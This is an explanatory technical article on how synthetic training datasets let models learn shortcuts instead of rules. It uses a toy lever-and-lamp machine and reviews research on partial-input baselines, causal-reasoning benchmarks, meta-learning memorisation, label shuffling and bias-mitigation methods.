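A high partial-input score does not prove that a model trained on the whole input uses the shortcut. *Partial-input baselines show that NLI models can ignore context, but they don't* (2022) edited the context to create examples that partial-input models get wrong, and models trained on both sentences got most of them right. *Measuring and Improving Attentiveness to Partial Inputs with Counterfactuals* (2023) covered more tasks and found that some models do rely on one part of the input, depending on the task and the data.

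### Must every part be uninformative?

*Competency Problems* (Gardner, Merrill and colleagues, 2021) sets the strictest standard for how low a partial-input score should be. It argues that in a language-understanding task, no single feature should carry any information about the label. The word "amazing" can occur in a bad review, after "not" or in sarcasm, so a model that predicts sentiment from that word alone has learned how reviewers usually write, not how words combine.

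They also show why collecting more data doesn't help. Suppose a dataset author discards examples with probability r when a certain word appears with an unexpected label. If the two labels would otherwise be equally common, the word appears with its expected label in 1/(2 − r) of the remaining cases, or 67% when r is one half. A larger sample only brings the measured share closer to 67%. Models learn such imbalances. Given a single word from SNLI, a trained model assigned the associated label 7.9 to 14.7 percentage points more probability if the word was strongly imbalanced than if it wasn't.

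Their test for an imbalance compares the observed share p̂ of a label with the share p₀ expected by chance, over n examples that contain the feature:

z = (p̂ − p₀) / √(p₀(1 − p₀)/n).

If lever 3 occurs 100 times in the faulty data, always with lamp 6, then p̂ is 1, p₀ is 1/7 and z is 24.5. A strict threshold for z that allows for testing all 49 combinations of lever and lamp is about 3.5. But with 10,000 examples per lever, a lamp that occurred in 15.6% of cases instead of the expected 14.3% would also cross the threshold, so a designer should check the size of an imbalance as well as its significance.

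Eisenstein (2022), in *Informativeness and Invariance*, a paper from the computational linguistics conference NAACL, argues that this is the wrong standard. He imagines reviews such as "The pizza was not too greasy". If the reviewers happen to like pizza, the word "pizza" predicts a positive review, but swapping it for "sushi" wouldn't change the sentiment, and the correlation may not hold in other data. "Delicious" also predicts a positive review, because of what it means. To make it uninformative, a dataset would need "was not delicious" as often as "was delicious", and a realistic language requires so many balances of this kind that data almost never meet them all. Even in perfectly balanced data, changing "delicious" to "disappointing" would still flip the label. Whether a word predicts the label therefore doesn't show whether it affects the label, and Eisenstein concludes that only knowledge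 of the task can show this.

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2022) point out in *On the Paradox of Learning to Reason from Data* that adding a rule to a generated logic problem can make more statements provable but never fewer. The number of rules therefore predicts the answer under any natural way of generating problems, even if the designer makes no mistake.

The lever machine also supports Eisenstein. Each lever lights a different lamp at each setting, so its lamps are equally common only if all seven settings appear equally often, which leaves no pairing of lever and setting to hold out for testing. But his criterion targets features that predict the label without affecting it, so it misses the fault in the lever data. Moving from lever 3 to lever 4 does change the lamp, although the link between lever and lamp is far stronger in the data than the rule makes it.

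The designer of a synthetic dataset has the causal knowledge that Eisenstein finds missing elsewhere, because the program is the causal model. The designer can let the program draw every part independently, measure how much each part reveals about the answer, and compare that with the actual dataset. In the faulty data, the entropy of the lamp given the lever is 0 bits, against 2.81 with a free dial. The difference comes from the pairing in the data, which is the fault to repair. For the machine whose lamp is always twice the lever, both figures are 0 and there is nothing to repair.

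### Testing the model

Auditing the data does not show what a trained model has learned. The table gives the expected accuracy of three solvers on the four tests for the lever machine. All three were trained on the faulty lever data. A lookup solver with no entry for a question picks a lamp uniformly at random, so chance accuracy is 14%. In the changed-rule test, the machine adds an extra 1, so the correct lamp changes for every old pairing.

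| Test | One-part lookup | Whole-pair lookup | Rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| New rendering of an old pairing | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Held-out pairing | 0% | 14% | 100% |
| Changed rule, old pairings | 0% | 0% | 100% if it uses demonstrations of the new machine, otherwise 0% |
| New cause | 14% | 14% | 100% if the lever has a number, otherwise 14% |

Held-out pairings separate the three solvers most clearly, and one-part lookup falls below chance on them. Whole-pair lookup would also fall to 0% if it used the answer from a stored pairing with the same lever or dial instead of guessing. If a model was trained on all 49 pairings, none can be held out, and only the last two tests can distinguish a lookup table from a rule. The LiMem score, which Xie and colleagues used on logic puzzles, is similar to comparing the results in the first row with results on questions whose answers have changed.

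A designer should score the held-out pairings separately, because on the whole grid one-part lookup gets 7 of the 49 pairings right, the same 14% that a guesser gets. The designer should also record which wrong lamp the model names. A model with a stored link gives lamp 6 for lever 3 at every setting, while a guesser's errors spread over the other lamps.

### Choosing the held-out pairings

A random tenth of the examples makes a poor test set even when the generator is sound. If the generator writes 1,000 examples of the lever machine, each pairing appears about 20 times. A pairing would be missing from training only if all 20 of its examples landed in the test set, which has a chance of about 1 in 10²⁰. The test set therefore contains only new renderings of pairings seen in training, and whole-pair lookup scores 100% on it. With the faulty data, one-part lookup also scores 100%.

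Zhang, Li and colleagues showed that a model can do well on new problems from the program that generated its training data and still fail on problems from another program. Each problem gives some facts and rules and asks whether a statement follows. The researchers used two programs to sample the same space of problems. One wrote random rules and then worked out the answers, and the other fixed the answers and then wrote rules to fit. They trained BERT, a language model from 2018, on problems from the first program. On new problems that needed six reasoning steps, it scored 95.5% if they came from the same program and 57.3% if they came from the other. BERT was large enough for the task, because the researchers also set its weights by hand so that it solved every problem. When they trained it on problems from both programs, a slight change to the second program still brought accuracy on six-step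 problems down to 55.2%. A designer can run the same check by writing a second program that generates problems for the same rule.

The designer has to choose the held-out pairings before writing any examples, and each part of a held-out pairing must still occur in training. If the designer draws 14 of the 49 pairings at random for training, there is a 48% chance that at least one lever never appears there, and test questions about that lever then measure how the model handles a new cause instead of a new pairing.

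Holding out a diagonal of the table avoids the problem. For example, a designer can hold out the seven pairings in which the dial is two steps ahead of the lever, wrapping from 6 to 0. These include lever 3 with the dial at 5, and each lever, dial setting and lamp occurs exactly once among them. The 42 pairings left for training are therefore balanced too.

One held-out diagonal has too few pairings to reveal a score below chance, because a guesser gets all seven wrong 34% of the time. With three diagonals, a guesser gets all 21 pairings wrong 4% of the time, but training then has only four settings per lever. Alternatively, a designer can train seven models, each with a different diagonal held out, and pool the results. Chang and colleagues' coverage program can then check whether a learner could work out any held-out pairing by substitution.

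### Questions that defeat co-occurrence

Each problem can also have its own causes and effects, which makes a table stored in training useless. A solver may still take a shortcut inside the problem by noting which objects were present when the effect occurred. *ACRE* (Zhang, Jia and colleagues, 2021) is a dataset that exposes this shortcut. It is based on experiments in which psychologists showed young children a machine that lights up when someone puts a "blicket" on it, and asked them which objects were blickets.

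Each ACRE problem shows six pictures of objects on the machine, which is either lit or unlit, and then asks four questions about other arrangements. The answer to each is on, off or undetermined. The table gives an example of each question type, with the accuracy of a program by Zhang, Jia and colleagues that tracks only the objects' co-occurrence with a lit machine. Guessing would score 33%.

| Question type | What the solver sees | Correct answer | Co-occurrence answer | Accuracy of the co-occurrence program |
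|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | A alone: on | A: on | On | 89% |
| Indirect | B alone: off. B with C: on | C: on | On | 99% |
| Screened-off | A alone: on. B alone: off. A with B: on | B: off | On | 7% |
| Backward-blocking | A alone: on. A with D: on | D: undetermined | On | 2% |

B was on the machine when it lit up, but A accounts for that, and B alone does nothing. The machine has always been lit when D was on it, but A would have lit it anyway, so D's effect can't be determined. The co-occurrence program averaged 46.6% over all the questions, which looks like weak but real ability. Only the separate scores show that it used the same strategy throughout.

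The neural networks that Zhang, Jia and colleagues trained scored between 33% and 44% overall. Several did better on direct and indirect questions than on screened-off and backward-blocking ones, but the gap was smaller than for the co-occurrence program. One network, MXGNet, scored 59% on backward-blocking questions and 15% on screened-off ones. It may have answered "undetermined" too often, so a high score on a single question type also proves little. The best system, which recognised the objects and then fitted a causal graph to the six pictures, scored 66% overall but only 12% on backward-blocking questions.

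ACRE also has a split whose test objects combine shapes, materials and colours in ways that don't occur in training, although each shape, material and colour does. The networks did about as well there as on the ordinary split, and the researchers took this as a sign of some causal reasoning. This is weak evidence, because the networks were close to guessing on both splits. Every problem also assigns its blickets afresh, so training contained no stable link between an object's appearance and its effect that the new combinations could disrupt.

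Researchers have since adapted ACRE for language models. *What is an "Abstract Reasoner"?* (2025) includes a version that replaces each picture with a caption listing every object and the state of the light. A model's failures on this version can't come from misperceiving the pictures.

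## How is the shortcut removed, and what does removal cost?

The lever data is faulty because its generator uses one random number twice, so the easiest fix is to use a separate random number for the dial. The designer can't train on all 49 pairings, because that would leave none for testing.

### Three settings for each lever

One compromise is to train on three settings per lever, which uses 21 pairings and holds out 28. The obvious choice is the setting with the lever's own number and the next two. Every lever, setting and lamp then occurs three times in training.

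This choice leaves a new regularity: the gap, meaning the dial minus the lever, counting round from 6 to 0, is always 0, 1 or 2. A learner can fit all 21 pairings by doubling the lever and adding the distance between lever and dial, measured the shorter way round. For lever 3 with the dial at 1, the distance is 2 and this rule gives lamp 1, but the correct lamp is 4. The rule is right on the seven held-out pairings with a gap of 3 and wrong on the other 21. Any rule that doubles the lever and adds a fixed amount for each gap will fit if the amounts for gaps 0, 1 and 2 are correct. The amounts for the other four gaps can each take any of seven values, so there are 7⁴ = 2,401 such rules.

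Choosing partners at random while keeping the counts equal avoids this. Three times, the program shuffles the seven settings and assigns one to each lever, starting again if a lever receives the same setting twice. Every setting still occurs three times, but some lamps may be more common than others, which a model could exploit, so the program also redraws until each lamp occurs three times. The table compares the obvious choice with one dataset that passes these checks.

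| Lever | Three nearest settings | Irregular settings | Lamps for the irregular settings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0, 1, 2 | 0, 2, 3 | 0, 2, 3 |
| 1 | 1, 2, 3 | 1, 3, 6 | 2, 4, 0 |
| 2 | 2, 3, 4 | 2, 4, 6 | 4, 6, 1 |
| 3 | 3, 4, 5 | 2, 3, 5 | 5, 6, 1 |
| 4 | 4, 5, 6 | 1, 4, 5 | 5, 1, 2 |
| 5 | 5, 6, 0 | 0, 5, 6 | 5, 3, 4 |
| 6 | 6, 0, 1 | 0, 1, 4 | 6, 0, 3 |

All seven gaps occur in the irregular version, and five of its pairings contradict the distance rule. For lever 2 with the dial at 6, for example, the rule gives lamp 0, but the dataset has lamp 1. The two datasets have identical partner counts and entropies, so an audit after a repair has to check the gap between lever and setting as well as each one separately.

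A network could still memorise all 21 examples in either version. The networks that Gu and colleagues trained on addition needed about a third of the cells in a 47-row table and a smaller share of larger tables, so 21 of the 49 cells in a seven-row table may be too few. A machine with 97 levers would probably be a better training set. With the coloured shapes, extra variety also helped only past a threshold. A built-in modular structure can reduce the number of partners needed, but only if the designer knows the right structure.

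### A hidden dial and one demonstration

The second repair sets the dial at random in each episode and hides the setting. The generator shows which lamp one lever lights, then asks about another lever. For example, if lever 2 lights lamp 6, the dial must be at 4, so lever 3 lights lamp 0.

Across episodes, lever 3 now lights all seven lamps equally often. The lever alone leaves log₂ 7, or about 2.81 bits, of uncertainty about the lamp, compared with 0 bits in the faulty data. The demonstration removes all of it, because

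lamp = (question lever + demonstrated lamp − demonstrated lever) mod 7.

A model that ignores the demonstration can be right only one time in seven.

This repair can introduce new shortcuts. If the program draws the two levers independently, the question repeats the demonstrated lever in one episode in seven, and in those episodes the model only has to copy the lamp. If the program forbids repeats, the correct lamp always differs from the demonstrated one, so a model that guesses among the other six is right one time in six. This does no harm if the designer compares scores with 17% instead of 14%. There are also only 7 × 7 × 6 = 294 different episodes, few enough for a network to memorise, so the designer should hold out some combinations of demonstrated lever and question lever.

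### Tasks that one function can solve

The lever fault also occurs in meta-learning, which trains a network on many small tasks so that it can learn a new one from a few examples. Each task, like an episode, has demonstrations and questions. *Meta-Learning without Memorization* (Yin, Tucker and colleagues, 2019) points out that a network can ignore the demonstrations if a single function answers the questions in every training task. Tasks are called "mutually exclusive" when no single function can do this.

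In image classification, researchers usually make tasks mutually exclusive by shuffling the labels, much as the hidden dial does for the levers. A dog may be class 1 in one task and class 3 in the next, so a model can never work out the label from the picture alone.

Yin and colleagues define complete memorisation as

I(ŷ*; D | x*, θ) = 0,

where ŷ* is the model's answer, D the demonstrations, x* the question and θ the weights learned from all the tasks. I is mutual information. When it is zero, changing the demonstrations never changes the answers. A designer can test for this by changing a demonstration. If lever 2 lights lamp 5 instead of lamp 6, the answer for lever 3 should change from lamp 0 to lamp 6.

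Ignoring the demonstrations does harm only if the correct answer depends on them. They give 2.81 bits of information about the answer on the machine with the hidden dial, but none on the machine whose lamp is always twice the lever, so a model is right to ignore them there.

In Yin and colleagues' main example, a network is given a greyscale picture of an object and must estimate how far the object has turned from a reference position, which is arbitrary and differs for each object. The researchers trained the network on 50 objects and tested it on 15 others. The network can learn to recognise each training object and recall its reference position, as in one-part lookup, where it recalls a lamp for each lever. This fails on a new object, because the network can learn that object's reference position only from the demonstrations.

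The second example is a system that suggests prescriptions to doctors. Each patient is a task, the patient's medical history supplies the demonstrations, and the symptoms are the question. The system can learn to recognise the training patients and ignore their histories, and would then adapt poorly to new patients. Shuffling can't fix this, because symptoms and treatments are linked, and training on random prescriptions would remove that link along with the shortcut.

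### Penalising stored information

For such cases, Yin and colleagues left the data alone and changed the training objective to

prediction error + β × information penalty,

where β sets the strength of the penalty. They tried two versions. The first adds noise to the network's internal code for the question and penalises the code for carrying much information. The second replaces each affected weight with a bell-shaped range of values and penalises the ranges for differing from a standard one, which makes storing facts about the training tasks costly. It leaves alone the weights that process the demonstrations, so the network can still use the demonstrations freely.

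They applied the penalties to two methods. MAML learns starting weights that adapt to a new task after a few training steps on the demonstrations. A conditional neural process (CNP) condenses the demonstrations into a summary and uses it to answer the question. The table gives results on new tasks for the penalty on weights. Pose error is the mean squared error on a scale where a full turn is 10, and lower is better. In the classification tests, each class kept one label throughout training, and the network saw one demonstration per class.

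| Test | Method | Without penalty | With penalty on weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pose, squared error | MAML | 5.39 | 2.26 |
| Pose, squared error | CNP | 8.48 | 2.89 |
| Handwritten characters, 20 classes | MAML | 7.8% | 83.3% |
| Photographs, 5 classes | MAML | 26.3% | 43.6% |

If the angles are spread evenly, always answering 5 gives a squared error of about 8.3, so the plain CNP had learned nothing useful for new objects. On the characters, plain MAML labelled 99.2% of the training questions correctly before adapting to any demonstration. With the penalty it scored 5%, which is chance, so it had to learn from the demonstrations. The result on photographs is less impressive, because a simple nearest-neighbour method scored 41.1%.

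Ordinary remedies for overfitting helped much less than the new penalty. Weight decay, which shrinks all the weights, reduced the CNP's pose error only to 6.86. It also restricts the weights that process the demonstrations, whereas the new penalty targets the path that lets the model answer without using them.

The version that penalised the internal code was unreliable. It worked on a simple curve-fitting test, but on the pose task it prevented memorisation only at some learning rates. Where it failed, lower training error went with higher test error. Yin and colleagues suspect that the network worked out the answer early and stored only that answer in its code, which takes little information. A network could easily do the same on the lever machine, where an answer needs at most 2.81 bits. Penalising the weights prevents this because the network still has to store the function that produces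 the answers.

Yin and colleagues also derived an upper bound on the error on new tasks, and this bound grows with the penalty. The guarantee is weak. With 50 objects, 15 questions each and errors scaled from 0 to 1, the bound at 95% confidence is about 0.9 even if the training error and the penalty are both zero. The bound motivates the form of the penalty, but the evidence that the penalty works comes from the experiments.

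No penalty could repair the original lever data, which contain no demonstrations for a network to use instead of its memory.

### A random key

Rajendran, Irpan and Jang (2020), in *Meta-Learning Requires Meta-Augmentation*, went back to changing the data. They treat a shuffle of the labels as an encryption key that the generator draws anew for each task and applies to demonstrations and questions alike. They proved that if the question and the altered answer together determine the original answer and the key, then

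H(altered answer | question) = H(answer | question) + H(key).

In the faulty lever data, the first term on the right is 0 bits, and randomly shifting the lamps by one of seven possible values adds 2.81 bits. The network must get at least that much information from the demonstrations. A second random shift would add nothing, because uncertainty over seven lamps can't exceed 2.81 bits.

MAML's accuracy on the photographs was 30.2% when each class kept its label. Shuffling the labels within the same groups of classes raised it to 42.7%, and also regrouping the classes at random raised it to 46.0%. Most of the gain therefore came from contradictory labels rather than more varied class groups. Two other methods, which compare a question with its nearest demonstrations, gained 5 to 6 points from regrouping but nothing from shuffling alone, because the order of the labels doesn't affect them.

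Shuffling makes no sense for an angle, so for the pose task Rajendran and colleagues added the same random offset to the angles of all the demonstrations and questions in a task. Offsets from a continuous range made MAML underfit, so it no longer learned even the training tasks well. Choosing from four fixed offsets, a key of only 2 bits, fixed this. They also found that the MAML baseline in the earlier work used too much weight decay. Correcting this lowered the error from 5.39 to 3.74, and the offsets lowered it further to 2.34, close to the 2.26 that Yin and colleagues reported for their penalty. The weak baseline may therefore account for more than half of the penalty's apparent improvement to MAML.

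Other researchers doubt that a key is enough. *Improving Generalization in Meta-learning via Task Augmentation* (2020) argues that adding the same noise to the labels of demonstrations and questions creates tasks with no additional information. This objection matters more for the pose task, where reading off an offset teaches a network nothing about objects, than for the levers, where the rule is to find the shift and apply it. *Improving Generalization in Meta-Learning via Meta-Gradient Augmentation* (2023) reports that mutually exclusive tasks broke the memorisation, but that it had almost fully returned after one more iteration and still interfered with adaptation.

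When MAML memorises, its weights after adaptation are nearly the same for every task. Pan, Rajak and Shrivastava (2021), in *Meta-Regularization by Enforcing Mutual-Exclusiveness*, penalised this similarity, and one version of their penalty allows similar tasks to have similar weights. They report accuracy gains of about 36% on handwritten characters whose labels never changed.

### Fictional names

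Language models can also draw stored answers from their pretraining text. A model may answer that penguins can't fly because it memorised the fact, even when the test is meant to measure reasoning from a stated exception. Recent generators guard against this by using invented names.

*DERELAB* (Sadhu, Shahad and Marino, 2026) generates conversations in which a general rule holds until a new fact overrides it. The objects have pronounceable but meaningless names such as Kitylu and Atool. After each new fact, a program traces the paths through the underlying graph and returns a single verdict of yes, no or unknown. The researchers generated 1,200 more examples from 20 random seeds to check that their results didn't depend on one draw.

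Sadhu and colleagues conclude that correct answers can only come from reasoning over the given premises, but a model can also guess among the three answers or react to surface cues. Their own design tests for one such cue by adding a negative-sounding fact after the conclusion has already failed, when it can't change the answer. Invented names keep a model from relying on prior knowledge, but they don't correct a flawed generator. The lever machine was also absent from pretraining, and its data still allowed a perfect score by lookup.

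Removing all familiar names would remove true regularities that a model might benefit from learning. In *Can Post-Training Transform LLMs into Causal Reasoners?*, Chen, Chen and Lu (2026) mixed three naming schemes in their causal problems: real names with sensible relations, real names with random relations (such as traffic congestion affecting appearance), and random four-letter strings. Everyday knowledge therefore helps in some problems and misleads in others, so a model does best by using the stated relations.

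Chen and colleagues' 14-billion-parameter model scored 27.2% on an existing benchmark, CaLM, before this training and 93.5% after supervised training followed by reinforcement learning. The latter is close to an in-distribution score, because they copied CaLM's construction method to make their training data. Their two reinforcement learning methods that trained on the model's own attempts averaged 92.8% on CaLM and 85.7% on reworded versions of the problems. The 7-point drop suggests that the models depended somewhat on the templates but kept most of the skill. Another of their test sets omits the sentence that names the quantity to compute, because a model could use that sentence to pick a memorised formula.

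### New tasks in every epoch

*FoundCause* (Blöbaum, Balasubramanian and Kasiviswanathan, 2026) trains a model to predict, from a table of measurements, which columns cause which others. All the training data are synthetic, so the model could learn to rely on clues the generator leaves in the tables instead of reasoning about causes. The paper uses several safeguards against this.

1. **New tasks.** The program generates about 15,200 tasks for each pass through the data (an epoch), of which about 2,200 are replays of tasks that the model got confidently wrong. The rest are nearly all new, with new causal graphs.
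2. **Shuffled columns.** The program puts the columns in random order, because a generator that writes causes first would otherwise give the answer away.
3. **Shared disturbances.** Rounding, measurement noise, changes of scale and similar distortions affect causes and effects alike, so a distorted column is no clue to the direction.
4. **Tables without a link.** In 200 two-column tasks per epoch, the program shuffles each column separately, which destroys any relation, and labels the pair as unconnected.

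New tasks help because each has its own graph, so the same table position can hold a cause in one task and an effect in another.

The safeguards have known gaps. In many simulated systems the spread of the values grows from causes to effects, and shuffling columns doesn't remove this clue. Blöbaum and colleagues rescale the model's inputs to remove it, but one of the statistics they supply still depends on the original scale. They also deliberately break the third safeguard in 35% of the two-column tasks, where they alter the cause or the effect specifically to imitate a collection of real cause-effect pairs.

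On 102 of those real pairs, the model got the direction right 76.5% of the time, compared with 67.6% for the next best method. It also had the best average score across 14 other real and semi-synthetic datasets, but its results were uneven. On one set of real measurements from cells, it found 9 of the 17 links and got the direction right for only one. The researchers retrained the model with various parts of its network removed, but they didn't retrain it with the safeguards removed, so each safeguard's contribution is unknown.

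More elaborate generators also have more places for mistakes. When Sileo and colleagues audited other collections, they confirmed serious defects in 13 of the 105 Reasoning Gym tasks and in nine generators in SynLogic, another collection. One scorer gave full marks to any non-empty answer, and one generator could display constraints that contradicted its stored solution. Repairing a generator can introduce such faults as easily as writing it did, so Sileo and colleagues reduce each confirmed failure to a minimal example and keep it as a permanent test.

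### Debiasing the training instead of the data

A designer who can't change the generator may try to train the model not to rely on a known shortcut. Ravichander, Stacey and Rei (2023) tested three methods for doing this on BERT in *When and Why Does Bias Mitigation Work?* Each method starts with the predictions of a model that relies only on the shortcut.

- **Reweighting** gives each example the weight 1 − p, where p is the probability that the shortcut-only model assigns to the correct answer.
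- **Product of experts** multiplies the two models' predictions during training, so the main model gains most from learning what the shortcut doesn't explain.
- **Confidence regularisation** trains the model to be less sure of its answer on examples that the shortcut solves.

Reweighting can work well on the levers if the fault is only partial. Suppose each lever appears with its own setting in 90% of its examples and with one other setting in 10%. The common pairing gets weight 0.1 and the rare one 0.9, so the two count equally in training. In the fully faulty data, p is 1 for every example, so every weight is 0 and nothing remains to train on.

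Ravichander and colleagues built six tasks with two shortcuts each, one known and one hidden. In the simplest, a model sees two lists of ten numbers and must decide whether the first list starts with the larger number. The known shortcut is an inserted symbol that matches the label, and the hidden one is a number that appears at the same place in both lists. The table gives the results for reweighting. The reliance score is 0.5 when the hidden shortcut has no influence on the model and 1 when the model always follows it. Accuracy is measured on test examples without either shortcut, where guessing gives 50%.

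| Task | Reliance on hidden shortcut, before | After | Accuracy, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Larger first number | 0.53 | 0.59 | 94.5% | 94.0% |
| Larger sum of five numbers | 0.61 | 0.90 | 83.0% | 80.1% |
| Sum divisible by 7, 11 or 13 | 0.69 | 1.00 | 49.9% | 49.9% |
| Synonym or antonym | 0.75 | 1.00 | 67.6% | 67.1% |
| "And" and "or" statements | 0.64 | 0.90 | 100% | 99.7% |
| What a pronoun refers to | 0.73 | 1.00 | 50.2% | 51.1% |

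Reweighting removed the known shortcut, lowering its reliance score from between 0.85 and 0.99 to about 0.5. But the models then relied more on the hidden shortcut, especially on tasks they couldn't learn, and their accuracy hardly changed. A designer who checked only the known shortcut would have counted this as a success. Ravichander and colleagues describe the shift as consistent, which is true of reweighting and product of experts, but confidence regularisation raised reliance on the hidden shortcut in three tasks and lowered it in the other three.

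The researchers then removed the hidden shortcut from the training data, leaving only the known one. Reweighting raised accuracy on the first task from 86.7% to 95.5%, but accuracy on the divisibility and pronoun tasks stayed at about 50% with every method. Removing the shortcut helps only if the model can learn the task. The models tested were small by current standards, although the same pattern appeared with the larger DeBERTa. A current model might manage the divisibility task, but a hidden shortcut would still be a risk wherever the intended rule is hard for the model.

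Another common remedy is to delete the examples that contain the shortcut. This did worst when the shortcut was common, because few examples remained. In the fully faulty lever data, it would delete every example.

### When storing is the right outcome

Some links are arbitrary, so a model has to memorise them. If the seven levers had names instead of numbers, even a model that had learned the rule would need to remember which number belongs to the brass lever. The faulty dataset needs more settings for each lever, but the link between names and numbers should stay fixed.

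Shuffling the numbers as well as the dial in every episode would destroy the rule, because the seven levers could then light the seven lamps in any of 5,040 orders. One demonstration would reveal one lever's lamp, but any other lever could still light any of the remaining six, and arithmetic could not narrow them down. Shuffled labels work in image classification because the demonstrations include every class, so the network can look up each new label. Showing every lever would take seven demonstrations and reduce the task to copying.

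The information penalty can also remove too much. When Yin and colleagues varied its weight, β, on the pose task, the networks memorised the objects if the penalty was weak and stored too little knowledge to do the task if it was too strong. They handled new objects well only at intermediate values. An adaptable network still needs to remember what objects look like, so a designer has to decide which links should stay fixed before choosing what to shuffle. The designer can't tell this from the training score or the entropy, because an arbitrary fact and an accidental pairing both leave 0 bits.
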